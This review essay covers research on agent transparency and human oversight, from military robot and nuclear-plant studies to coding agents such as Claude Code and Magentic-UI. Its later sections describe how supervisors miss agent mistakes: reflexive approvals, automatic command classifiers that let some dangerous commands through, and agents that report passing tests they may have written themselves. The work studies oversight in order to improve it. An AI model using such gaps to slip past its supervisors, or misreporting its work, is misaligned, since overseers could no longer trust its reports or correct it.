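The IMPACT experiments come closest to the task of deciding which drone to send. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked participants to defend a military base with uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended Plan A, which was not always the better one. Participants had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and two relevant intelligence messages that arrived mixed with two irrelevant ones.

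The researchers compared three displays. The simplest showed only the basic plan. Another added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour with factors such as speed. The fullest also showed projections and their uncertainty. For example, it warned that fog might affect a vehicle's speed and made the matching wedge and vehicle icon transparent.

Participants accepted 87 per cent of the good recommendations when they saw the reasons, which Bhaskara reports as an improvement of 11 points over the basic plan. The fullest display raised acceptance to 89 per cent, which is no real difference. People also rejected more of the bad recommendations as transparency increased, and they made the best decisions overall with the fullest display. Response times and workload stayed about the same. This is some of the better evidence that transparency can help people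 catch an agent's mistakes.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a follow-up that separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. All three displays gave reasons. One added forecasts, and another added both forecasts and uncertainty, such as a note that the length of a search was unknown and that the agent was assuming a short one. The research team's summary, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, reports that people again made the best decisions with the most information, and again without more workload. But this time they took significantly longer to respond.

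The layout may explain the delay. The researchers had moved most of the transparency information from the map to a separate area below it, so participants had to look back and forth to match the text to the vehicles. If so, designers could avoid some of the delay by keeping reasons next to the things they explain. But participants may simply have needed time to read the extra sentences, in which case a better layout would help less.

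The two experiments also gave conflicting results on whether people like to see uncertainty. Bhaskara reports that Mercado and colleagues found trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, and usability ratings rose as well. In the follow-up, adding uncertainty lowered usability ratings. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing it may reduce usability and trust. That risk alone doesn't justify removing it, because an operator should trust a plan less when the agent is unsure of it.

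Faster decisions can also be a bad sign, because operators may be checking less. In another experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, airline pilots assessed software that chose alternative landing sites for aircraft that could not reach their destinations. The pilots checked the proposed diversions less when the software was more transparent. They may have needed fewer checks because the display already showed what they needed to know, or they may have found the explanation convincing and stopped checking. To tell which, researchers would need to see how the pilots respond when the software proposes a bad diversion.

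### Monitoring a robot

The Autonomous Squad Member is the simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers. Early experiments with it were discouraging. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had three groups of 15 students watch the robot's display through six scenarios. One group saw only the state of four resources, including the battery and communications, in green, yellow or red. Another also saw zones on the map where, for example, shelling or radio jamming might affect the robot. The last group saw the zones, how certain the zones were, and the resources the robot expected to have left at the end.

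During each scenario, the software paused and participants answered questions such as which resource had last fallen. On the four questions used to compare all the groups, average scores were 78.2 per cent with the resources alone, 78.4 per cent with the zones and 76.0 per cent with the forecasts. A combined test of the four questions was significant (p = 0.014), but no comparison between any two displays was. With only 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

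Limiting a test to questions that every display can answer makes it fairer, but the test then can't measure the main benefit of showing more. In this comparison, for example, Boyce and colleagues excluded a question about why the robot's resources had fallen, because the simplest display didn't contain the answer. People who saw only the resources scored 31 per cent on that question, compared with 86 per cent for those who also saw the zones and 79 per cent for those who saw everything.

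Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction*, also found no improvement in situation awareness, but concluded that transparency helped people calibrate their trust without excess workload.

A later experiment with the robot had better results. One display showed SAT level 1, another showed levels 1 and 2, a third showed all three levels, and the fourth showed all three with uncertainty. Each participant used all four displays, in varying order, while also watching a virtual environment for threats. Comparing each person's results across displays removes much of the variation between individuals, so smaller effects are easier to detect.

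Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants understood the robot's reasons better when they saw all three levels than when they saw levels 1 and 2. They also predicted its future state better than with either of the simpler displays. The effects were moderate, with η² (the share of the variation in scores that the display accounts for) of about 0.06. Trust was also highest with all three levels (η² = 0.097). Workload didn't differ between displays, and showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

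Forecasts improved people's understanding of reasons, perhaps because a reason is easier to grasp when its consequence is shown. For example, if the display lists saving time as the robot's priority, a detour looks strange until the forecast shows how much longer the direct path would take. SAT's levels may therefore be a poor guide to which information supports which kind of awareness.

Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which each look at the robot's display lasted longer when it showed more information. That may mean people were thinking harder, even though questionnaires in other squad-member studies found no extra workload. Looking at a screen for longer is also a problem in itself for a soldier who should be watching the surroundings.

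None of the squad-member participants could correct the robot, so these studies can't show whether better understanding would have led to better decisions. The experiment with ship navigators has the same limitation.

### Supervising a nuclear plant

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, which makes its findings unusually relevant to professional supervision. The experiments show that transparency can work for one kind of automation and fail for another.

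In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual components of the plant. The transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the component it was controlling, and operators also had dedicated displays for examining controllers and programs in detail. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators with more transparency responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more deviations, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex.

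Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the automation also gave spoken feedback, and only when this feedback covered both what had failed and why. Operators rated their own awareness, and such ratings mostly reflect confidence, but the performance results don't depend on them.

The third experiment is the most important here because the automation behaved like an agent. It took over procedures across the whole plant and carried out a cold start-up while the operators monitored it and stepped in if something interrupted it. In the less transparent condition, they had to work out what it was doing from the plant's readings. The more transparent condition added two displays showing the current step, alerts, planned actions and a history of the agent's actions.

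The additional displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement. Operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that the benefits they found for components will extend to agents.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest two reasons. Monitoring the agent as well as the plant may have been too much for the operators, and the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the process. An operator who closely follows an agent's list of completed steps can miss a pressure reading that shows one of those steps has gone wrong.

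The automation and the layout changed together, because component information appeared next to the component while information about the agent appeared on separate screens. The third experiment therefore can't show whether agents are harder to make transparent or the separate screens were the problem. A direct test would run the same start-up with the agent's next action marked on the plant diagram, beside the valve or pump it is about to use.

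Two studies of uncrewed aircraft support tying information to the task. Operators had better situation awareness and lower workload when the aircraft showed changes to its flight path or stated what it could currently do, such as follow the path but not control its own altitude. In a simpler navigation task, a robot gave participants longer messages explaining that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision". Their situation awareness did not improve, perhaps because most people can guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle. They also reported more workload, chiefly on the scale for physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

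### A reason helped until the agent added its age

RoboLeader is an agent that helps one person manage several robots. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used it in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* to study complacency, which here means accepting recommendations that should be rejected. Participants supervised a convoy of a crewed ground vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. They also had to look for threats and answer messages from a commander, so they had good reason to let the agent choose the route.

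When RoboLeader recommended a new route, one group received only the recommendation. A second group also received the reason, such as dense fog. A third received the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, participants had information about hazards on the current route but none about the alternative. Those who saw a reason without its age were less complacent and chose better routes than those who saw no reason, and their workload was no higher. When the age was added, complacency and performance returned to about the level of the group that saw no reason. Both of these groups trusted the agent more than the best-performing group did, so choosing a display by its trust ratings would have led to worse route choices.

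Wright and colleagues attribute the result to ambiguity. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened since, and nothing on the screen helped participants decide which. A busy person who can't interpret a warning may find it easiest to accept the agent's judgement.

This seems to conflict with the earlier suggestion that showing the age of an equipment record could help a drone's operator. The difference is probably whether the operator can act on the age. A drone's operator who sees that the records are nine days old can ask the technician whether anyone has fitted a camera since, but RoboLeader's participants had no equivalent check. The display could have made the age more useful by showing what it implied, for example "fog reported an hour ago; it usually lasts three hours here", or by letting the operator request a new report.

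In the second experiment, participants received information about both routes, and reasons had little effect on complacency, which makes sense because people could now compare the routes themselves. Showing the age of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided faster. People who had scored high for complacency on a questionnaire beforehand did worse than low scorers when the agent gave reasons, but not when it gave none. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, reasons hurt the complacent participants more than they helped anyone.

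How much an agent's reason helps the operator therefore depends partly on what else the operator can see. The reason gives the operator something to question when the agent is the only source of information about a route, but it may mostly serve as an argument for agreeing when the operator can already see the hazards on both routes.

### Letting operators ask for more detail

If too much detail can hurt, perhaps operators should choose when to see it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. They expected people who asked for detail to value it more, study it more carefully and so catch more mistakes.

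Participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions, with advice from software called the Recommender. They had to compare how long each vehicle would take, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower scores on these factors were better, and the factors had different weights in each mission. Symbols on the map showed conditions that changed a vehicle's scores, such as rain on its path.

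In an invented example, time counts for 80 per cent of the decision, and two vehicles are equal on everything else. Vehicle 1 has a time score of 30 and Vehicle 2 has 35, where lower is better. Rain adds 10 to Vehicle 1's score, raising it to 40, so Vehicle 2 is the better choice. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, it recommends Vehicle 1.

The low-detail display showed only the importance the Recommender assigned to each factor. The high-detail display also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of how it calculated the scores. In the example, the map would show rain on Vehicle 1's path, but the rain symbol would be missing from Vehicle 1's bar. A careful participant could therefore find the mistake by comparing the map with the bar.

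The Recommender was right on 80 per cent of missions. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a relevant condition, miscalculated the condition's effect, or both. On some missions it made a small error but still recommended the right vehicle, so participants couldn't safely reject its advice whenever they spotted an error. They could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance, and after every mission they learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

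Everyone completed 50 missions with low detail, 50 with high detail and 50 on which they could choose. The effects in this table are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large:

| | First experiment (73 students) | Second experiment (88 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which people chose high detail | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
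| People who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Gain in hits from high detail, compared with low | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gain in hits from free choice, compared with low | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Change in correct rejections | Not significant | Not significant |
| Change in ability to tell good advice from bad | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.07) |

Letting people choose the level of detail was no better than always showing them high detail. In the first experiment, free choice was also associated with a higher workload, perhaps because choosing takes effort. In the second, people trusted the Recommender slightly more with free choice than with low detail (d = 0.24), but they were no better at telling when it was wrong.

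People were reluctant to ask even though the detail appeared immediately and didn't clutter the screen. In the first experiment they could preview each mission for six seconds. They rated the missions on which they then asked for detail as harder, with an average of 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.9 for the rest. The stakes made no significant difference. People asked on 40 per cent of missions where a mistake would cost more of their bonus and on 37 per cent of the others.

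An agent can be wrong on a mission that looks easy, so operators who ask for more information only when a mission looks hard may miss its mistakes. The rain example looks easy because a single factor dominates, so many people wouldn't open the graph that reveals the mistake.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may have misjudged how difficult the missions were or how well they could do without help. The researchers don't conclude that people asked for the detail too rarely. People asked more often on harder missions, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway, so comparing missions with and without the detail wouldn't show whether it helped.

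In an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues, people who could request information did so on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and about as accurately. Letting operators request information may therefore save time compared with making them read everything, even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

The participants were novices who were still learning, which may have hidden some of the benefit. In the second experiment, participants saw each level of detail in a separate block. In the last block, those with high detail distinguished good advice from bad better than those with low detail (d = 0.60), but there was no such difference in the first block. Trained operators might therefore benefit more from the graphs. Each participant also saw only about ten pieces of bad advice in each set of 50 missions, so the experiments measured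 correct rejections less precisely than hits.

### More hits, but no more mistakes caught

Tatasciore and colleagues got weaker results in these two experiments than in their earlier work, so they pooled the two with four of their previous experiments on very similar tasks. The analysis compared high with low detail and left out missions with free choice. On average, high detail produced more hits, faster correct decisions, lower workload, and higher trust and usability ratings. It also made people better at telling good advice from bad. But it did not significantly increase correct rejections, and it made people more inclined to agree with the agent.

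It sounds contradictory that people can become better at recognizing bad advice without rejecting more of it. Signal detection theory explains how, by separating sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell good proposals from bad, from bias (c), the general inclination to accept or reject:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of good proposals the operator accepts, F is the share of bad ones they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting.

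Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are good. These invented results follow the pattern in the pooled analysis:

| | Low detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 70 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Bad proposals rejected | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 84 | 88 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| Bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The operator has become better at telling good plans from bad ones, but also more inclined to accept any plan. Both changes make the operator more likely to accept good plans, but they cancel out for bad plans, so the operator still accepts six bad ones.

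With the higher sensitivity but the original bias, the operator would accept about 72 good proposals and reject 15 bad ones. That makes 87 right decisions, one fewer than in the high-detail column, but it stops one more bad plan. If rejecting a good plan costs 1 point and accepting a bad one costs 20, the totals are:

- **Low detail:** 10 + 6 × 20 = 130
- **High detail:** 6 + 6 × 20 = 126
- **High detail with the original bias:** 8 + 5 × 20 = 108

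High detail cuts the number of wrong decisions by a quarter, from 16 to 12, but their cost by only about 3 per cent. A study that reported only accuracy and sensitivity would make the display look much more protective than it is, so researchers should also report hits and correct rejections separately.

The pooled result is limited because all six experiments came from one research programme and used much the same task. A benefit too small to reach significance could still matter, and Mercado and colleagues found more correct rejections in a different task. But the bias towards agreeing has also been reported beyond this programme's latest work. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) notes that some studies had found no benefit from transparency, or even less accurate decisions because people leaned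 towards agreeing.

Other reviews are more optimistic. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens among the evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without requiring more time or effort. This finding is compatible with the pooled analysis, since more hits raise accuracy even when correct rejections stay the same.

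### Can designers avoid the bias towards agreeing?

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of an agent's recommendation from that of the information accompanying it. Participants decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation, even though they seemed to scrutinize the information more without one. Additional information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. A recommendation may give people a specific claim to check, whereas people given only the information have to do the whole comparison themselves.

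A confidence figure doesn't seem an adequate substitute for reasons either. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that transparency helped people use automated advice more accurately, but information about the automation's confidence did not. A single figure doesn't show where the problem is, and an agent that has overlooked the rain could still be very confident.

Increasing the penalty for mistakes has had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a similar task in which people checked advice more and rejected more of the bad advice when the penalty was larger. They used the same method in their own first experiment and found no effect on accuracy. Operators may also lack the opportunity to be careful. In the programme's previous experiments, people used advice less well under time pressure or when doing other tasks at the same time, and transparency didn't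 make up for this.

Designers could instead make the discrepancy obvious. The high-detail display contained evidence of a mistake, but participants had to notice that a symbol on the map was missing from a graph. Software could list each condition on the map and mark whether the agent's calculation included it. This would help only if the list came from a separate check of the map, because an agent that had missed the rain would also leave it off the list.

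### Displays that adjust themselves

Tatasciore and colleagues call a display adaptable when the operator chooses how much it shows. An adaptive display would adjust this automatically, for example by showing more when the operator seems too trusting and less when they seem overloaded. In theory, this could overcome the main weakness of adaptable displays, which is that operators who don't suspect a mistake have no reason to ask for more detail.

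The software would first have to estimate trust and workload. It could estimate them from how often and how quickly the operator accepts proposals, where the operator looks, or occasional ratings. All of these are ambiguous. An operator who accepts 30 proposals in a row, each within three seconds, may be complacent, or may be an expert working with an agent that was right every time. Planted mistakes would be more informative, because they show whether the operator accepts bad proposals as readily as good ones. But nobody should plant them in a live mission without making sure that the software will block any that the operator accepts.

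The two aims can also conflict. RoboLeader's participants had several jobs at once, which is when people are most likely to be both overloaded and too trusting:

| | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| **Too little trust** | Show reasons and past performance | Show one decisive reason |
| **Too much trust** | Show reasons and ask the operator to check one | More detail could overload the operator, and less could encourage blind approval |

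No amount of detail solves the problem in the last cell. It would be better to delay proposals that can wait, pass some of the operator's other work to a colleague, or have the agent take the safest available action until the operator is free.

In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, high detail did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The experiment mixed missions with low and high detail, so the display changed unpredictably. The researchers suspect that this switching stopped participants from developing a consistent way of using the graphs, though the preview before each mission may also have reduced the benefit. An adaptive display could cause the same difficulty because it would switch in a similar way. It should probably keep each item in the same place and change only its prominence, so operators always know where to look.

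More modest forms of adaptation may be easier to justify. Tatasciore and colleagues propose showing people an estimate of each mission's difficulty, possibly based on how well they have handled similar missions without help, and letting them decide whether they want more detail. Researchers would still have to test whether this improves decisions. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest adjusting how much of its reasoning the agent shows to suit the operator's knowledge and tendency to complacency. The operator would have to tell the agent what they already know.

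Software could also adapt what it shows to the proposal instead of the operator. For the drone, it might display the reasons whenever a plan relies on old records, passes close to a limit or would be hard to reverse. These conditions are much easier to measure than trust, and detecting them doesn't depend on the operator feeling that something is wrong. But they cover only the kinds of mistake that designers foresaw, so a random sample of ordinary-looking proposals should also get a full review.

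## What do language-model agents show the people who supervise them?

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the steps and calls tools such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for three years. The agent finds 4,120 accounts with no login in that time, deletes them and reports that all tests pass. But some of those customers were paying for subscriptions that renew automatically, so they had no reason to log in.

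The developer could have prevented this by noticing that the agent had treated "no login" as "unused". Current agents offer several chances to notice such mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's Claude Cowork shows a task's progress and the agent's current activity, according to *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that adds an editable plan and a live view of the agent's browser.

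This is roughly what such interfaces would show for the deleted accounts, sorted by SAT level:

| Item | In the example | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed plan | Find accounts with no login for three years, delete them, run the tests | 1 |
| Permission request | The exact delete command, with buttons to approve or refuse it | 1 |
| Log of tool calls | Searched 14 files, ran a query, deleted 4,120 accounts | 1 |
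| Reasoning text | "Last login is the best sign that an account is inactive" | 2 |
| Record of changes | Each line of code that the agent added or removed | 1 |
| Written summary | "Removed 4,120 inactive accounts. All tests pass." | 1, sometimes 2 |

Almost everything here is level 1. None of it predicts the outcome, such as how many paying customers will lose their accounts. SAFE-AI would count the plan's remaining steps as projection once the agent starts work, but a list of steps doesn't show their effects.

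### Costs, confidence and constraints

A language-model agent can write a plan without calculating its cost, so it may have no cost to show, unlike planning software that compares plans by cost. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, recommend that agents suggest subtasks with their resource costs and a preview of what each would do. The 17 experienced developers they interviewed mostly worked at well-funded companies and cared little about cost, so people with smaller budgets may need this information more.

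An interface could estimate how long a task will take from earlier runs, which might also help people spot failures. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed. Some of the developers already treated an unusually long run as a warning sign. A display that showed "usually two minutes, now six" would help people with less experience notice it too.

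An agent's confidence is harder to show. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 per cent of the time, but sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Adding a confidence percentage would help only if it matched how often the agent was right.

Constraints may apply without appearing on the screen. A developer can put customer records on a deny list, which blocks certain actions, or write "never delete paying customers" in the agent's instructions. Software enforces the deny list, but the model may not follow the instruction. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had never changed the default settings, and might not have known which limits applied. An interface should therefore list the active constraints and mark the ones that software enforces. Magentic-UI has one such constraint, an optional list of permitted websites. The agent needs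 the user's approval to visit any other site.

### Editing the plan

Magentic-UI writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can change or regenerate the plan, and the agent doesn't start until the user accepts it. Mozannar and colleagues note that a plan written as a computer program would be more flexible but harder for users to understand.

They tested this kind of help by having a second language model play the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the agent alone got 30.3 per cent right. With a simulated user that had a human-written solution to each question, it got 51.9 per cent right, although it asked for help on only 10 per cent of them. With a simulated user that had no solutions but ran on a stronger model, it got 42.6 per cent right.

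Real supervisors seldom have the solution in front of them and, unlike a simulated user, they can get bored. The simulated user with the solutions also supplied the final answer on 18 per cent of the questions, so the gain didn't come only from better plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, describes a less encouraging experiment with 248 people. In a simulation, an agent handled six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

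The currency task shows how a plausible plan can mislead people. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent could perform only one action for each main step, but its plan put both transactions in the same step. Of the people who couldn't edit the plan, 80 to 89 per cent trusted it to produce the right outcome, but it failed every time. Most of those who could edit it also got a wrong result, although a tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

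This table shows how often the agent completed a task correctly:

| Task | No involvement | Checked steps | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing fixed a few of the flawed currency plans but introduced errors into some correct alarm plans. Checking each step helped most with the trip, where the agent had a good plan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The differences between the averages were not statistically significant, and being involved in both stages increased people's workload.

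Approving a good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. Of 717 cases with a top-quality plan, 235 still failed, mostly because the agent filled in the wrong details or couldn't produce a valid action.

People may have judged the plans better than the experiment suggests. For a task about paying a credit card bill, the researchers rated the plan as flawed and counted anyone who trusted it as wrong, but the agent still succeeded 78 per cent of the time without help. The agent's failure rates are also out of date, because it used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. People may well continue to trust tidy plans, though, because better models write more convincing ones.

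Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium prices at the same time. Participants usually edited plans to add preferences the agent couldn't have known. This may be the best use of an editable plan. The developer with the unused accounts, for example, could add "keep anyone who has paid this year" without finding a fault in the agent's logic. But three participants were disappointed when the agent didn't incorporate their changes, so an interface should also show how an edit changes what the agent will do.

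### Asking permission

Permission requests are supposed to catch mistakes that get past the plan. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscriptions to "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action may go ahead. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, was that users were approving 97 per cent of requests.

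Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A user who approves 97 per cent refuses 30, which could include all ten dangerous requests or none of them.

Anthropic tested this with commands it knew were dangerous. According to Hyrax, a software company that summarized the results, testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate didn't fall during a session.

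These figures are strong evidence against having agents ask about every command, though Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents work without interruption. The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands. It also might not have saved the paying customers' accounts, because the developer did ask the agent to delete accounts, and a check for dangerous commands can't be relied on to catch a misunderstood request.

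Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, and Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. That is plausible, because a plan is easier to relate to the goal than a single command. But people may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they catch flawed plans, and most participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* failed to catch them.

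Magentic-UI asks less often by considering whether the user could undo an action. Its developers label each type of action in advance:

- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling: the agent goes ahead.
- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file: the user must approve it.
- **Possibly irreversible**, such as clicking a button: a language model decides whether to ask.

Six of the 12 participants thought the agent didn't need their approval to add an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing an action, which makes sense when the action is nearly right.

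The content of a request matters as well as its timing. A request that shows only a delete command gives the developer little to judge it by. If it also showed the number of accounts, whether a backup existed, and ten sample accounts with their latest payments, the developer could see the problem in a few seconds.

### Watching less and interrupting more

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with at least 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

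Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users step in more when something seems unusual. They may have learned to recognize problems. But interruptions would probably rise anyway when users turn approvals off, because they then have to interrupt a bad step instead of refusing it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, cautions that some people may just have been adjusting the settings to their preferences. The figures also don't show how many interruptions prevented a mistake.

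The median turn lasted 45 seconds, short enough to watch. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Operators are unlikely to watch a log all night. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes to review.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched the agent work, even on shorter tasks. They set limits before giving the agent a task, planned with it, occasionally monitored it, and reviewed the results. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. They discussed reviewing afterwards more than any other form of oversight.

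This supports the view that developers review more than they watch, but the interviews did not measure how long they spent on each. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers. Interviewees tended to give agents small tasks, which makes watching less necessary. Some had another reason not to intervene midway. For example, one found that correcting an agent didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

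How thoroughly they reviewed depended on what was at stake. One developer approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. To save time, developers relied on four assumptions:

- **The agent followed its plan.** Some checked the plan instead of the work.
- **Code that passes its tests is correct.** This depends on the tests, which the agent may have written.
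- **A quick look will reveal problems.** Developers skimmed summaries, file lists and the names of functions.
- **The agent is probably right about unfamiliar things.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

None of the four would reveal the problem with the deleted accounts. The agent followed its plan, the tests passed, the summary looked normal, and a developer who had never worked on billing might not know that subscriptions renew without a login.

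Each correction also slows reviewing. After asking for a fix, developers felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. An interface could reduce this work by showing only what had changed since the version they last read and flagging any change outside the part they asked the agent to fix.

### Finding mistakes in finished work

Wu and colleagues tested whether a diagram could help with this kind of review. Their software, Trace2Flow, uses a language model to turn the log of a finished task into a graph, where each box is an operation and the arrows show how data passed between them. For the deleted accounts, the graph would have an arrow to the deletion from the login records but not from the payment records.

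Twenty people who used agents at least weekly reviewed finished tasks in 46 sessions. In half the sessions they saw the request, a progress list modelled on Claude Cowork's, and the results. In the other half they could also open the graph. This is how often they correctly judged that the agent had not completed the task properly:

| Mistake | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
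| One of three lists of books was missing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| All sessions | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The graph helped most when the mistake affected its structure, such as a missing branch for the third list. It helped little with the fictional place, because the agent had carried out the right steps using false information, which a reviewer could notice only by opening the CV.

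People who checked only the results were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed the agent had done the job. People who compared sources, such as the request and the results, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. They may just have been more careful, but an interface could encourage such comparisons by placing each part of the request beside the evidence that the agent had done it.

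Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The study therefore measured how often people caught mistakes, but not how often they would have wrongly rejected good work. The graph may have helped people find mistakes, or it may partly have made them more suspicious of any result. A follow-up with some correctly completed tasks could distinguish the two.

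### What to show before, during and after

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide what an agent should communicate, when and how. The content has three levels, much like SAT's. The timing depends on whether the information concerns an immediate action, a short-term plan or a long-term goal. The agent can communicate through vision, sound or touch.

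When an agent is deleting accounts from a database, "deleting batch 4 of 12" describes an immediate action, "back up, delete, then test" is a short-term plan, and "reduce the database without losing customers" is the long-term goal. Li and colleagues advise against mixing these in one message. They recommend giving people reasons and projections when they are planning or uncertain, and brief updates on the agent's state while it is working. People who know a task well need less explanation because they can infer the agent's intentions from what it does.

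This advice fits how the developers worked, since they put effort into planning and rarely watched the agent run. It suggests moving the reasoning text from the running log into the plan, where "I will use last login to decide which accounts are inactive" would be much easier to notice. Li and colleagues illustrate their scheme with scenarios, but it still needs testing with users.

People who come back to a finished or half-finished task need to know what the agent did while they were away. Some of Magentic-UI's users found this hard to work out, and two suggested a summary of each task's current state. For an agent that has worked all night, the summary could begin with the decisions the user didn't see, such as how the agent interpreted an ambiguous word or where it departed from the plan.

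### Several agents at once

Some systems divide a task between several agents. In Magentic-UI, a lead agent gives steps to others that browse the web, write code or handle files, and the plan names the agent responsible for each step. With several agents, information can also get lost when one hands work to another. Suppose one agent lists the unused accounts and notes that some have subscriptions, but a second agent receives only the account numbers and deletes every account. Each agent's log would look reasonable by itself, because the mistake happened in the handover.

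For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who had built multi-agent systems at a large technology company. One wanted to see what information each agent had at every moment, because that information could become corrupted. Another wanted a log of what information the agents fetched, which tools they chose and why, and how they interacted.

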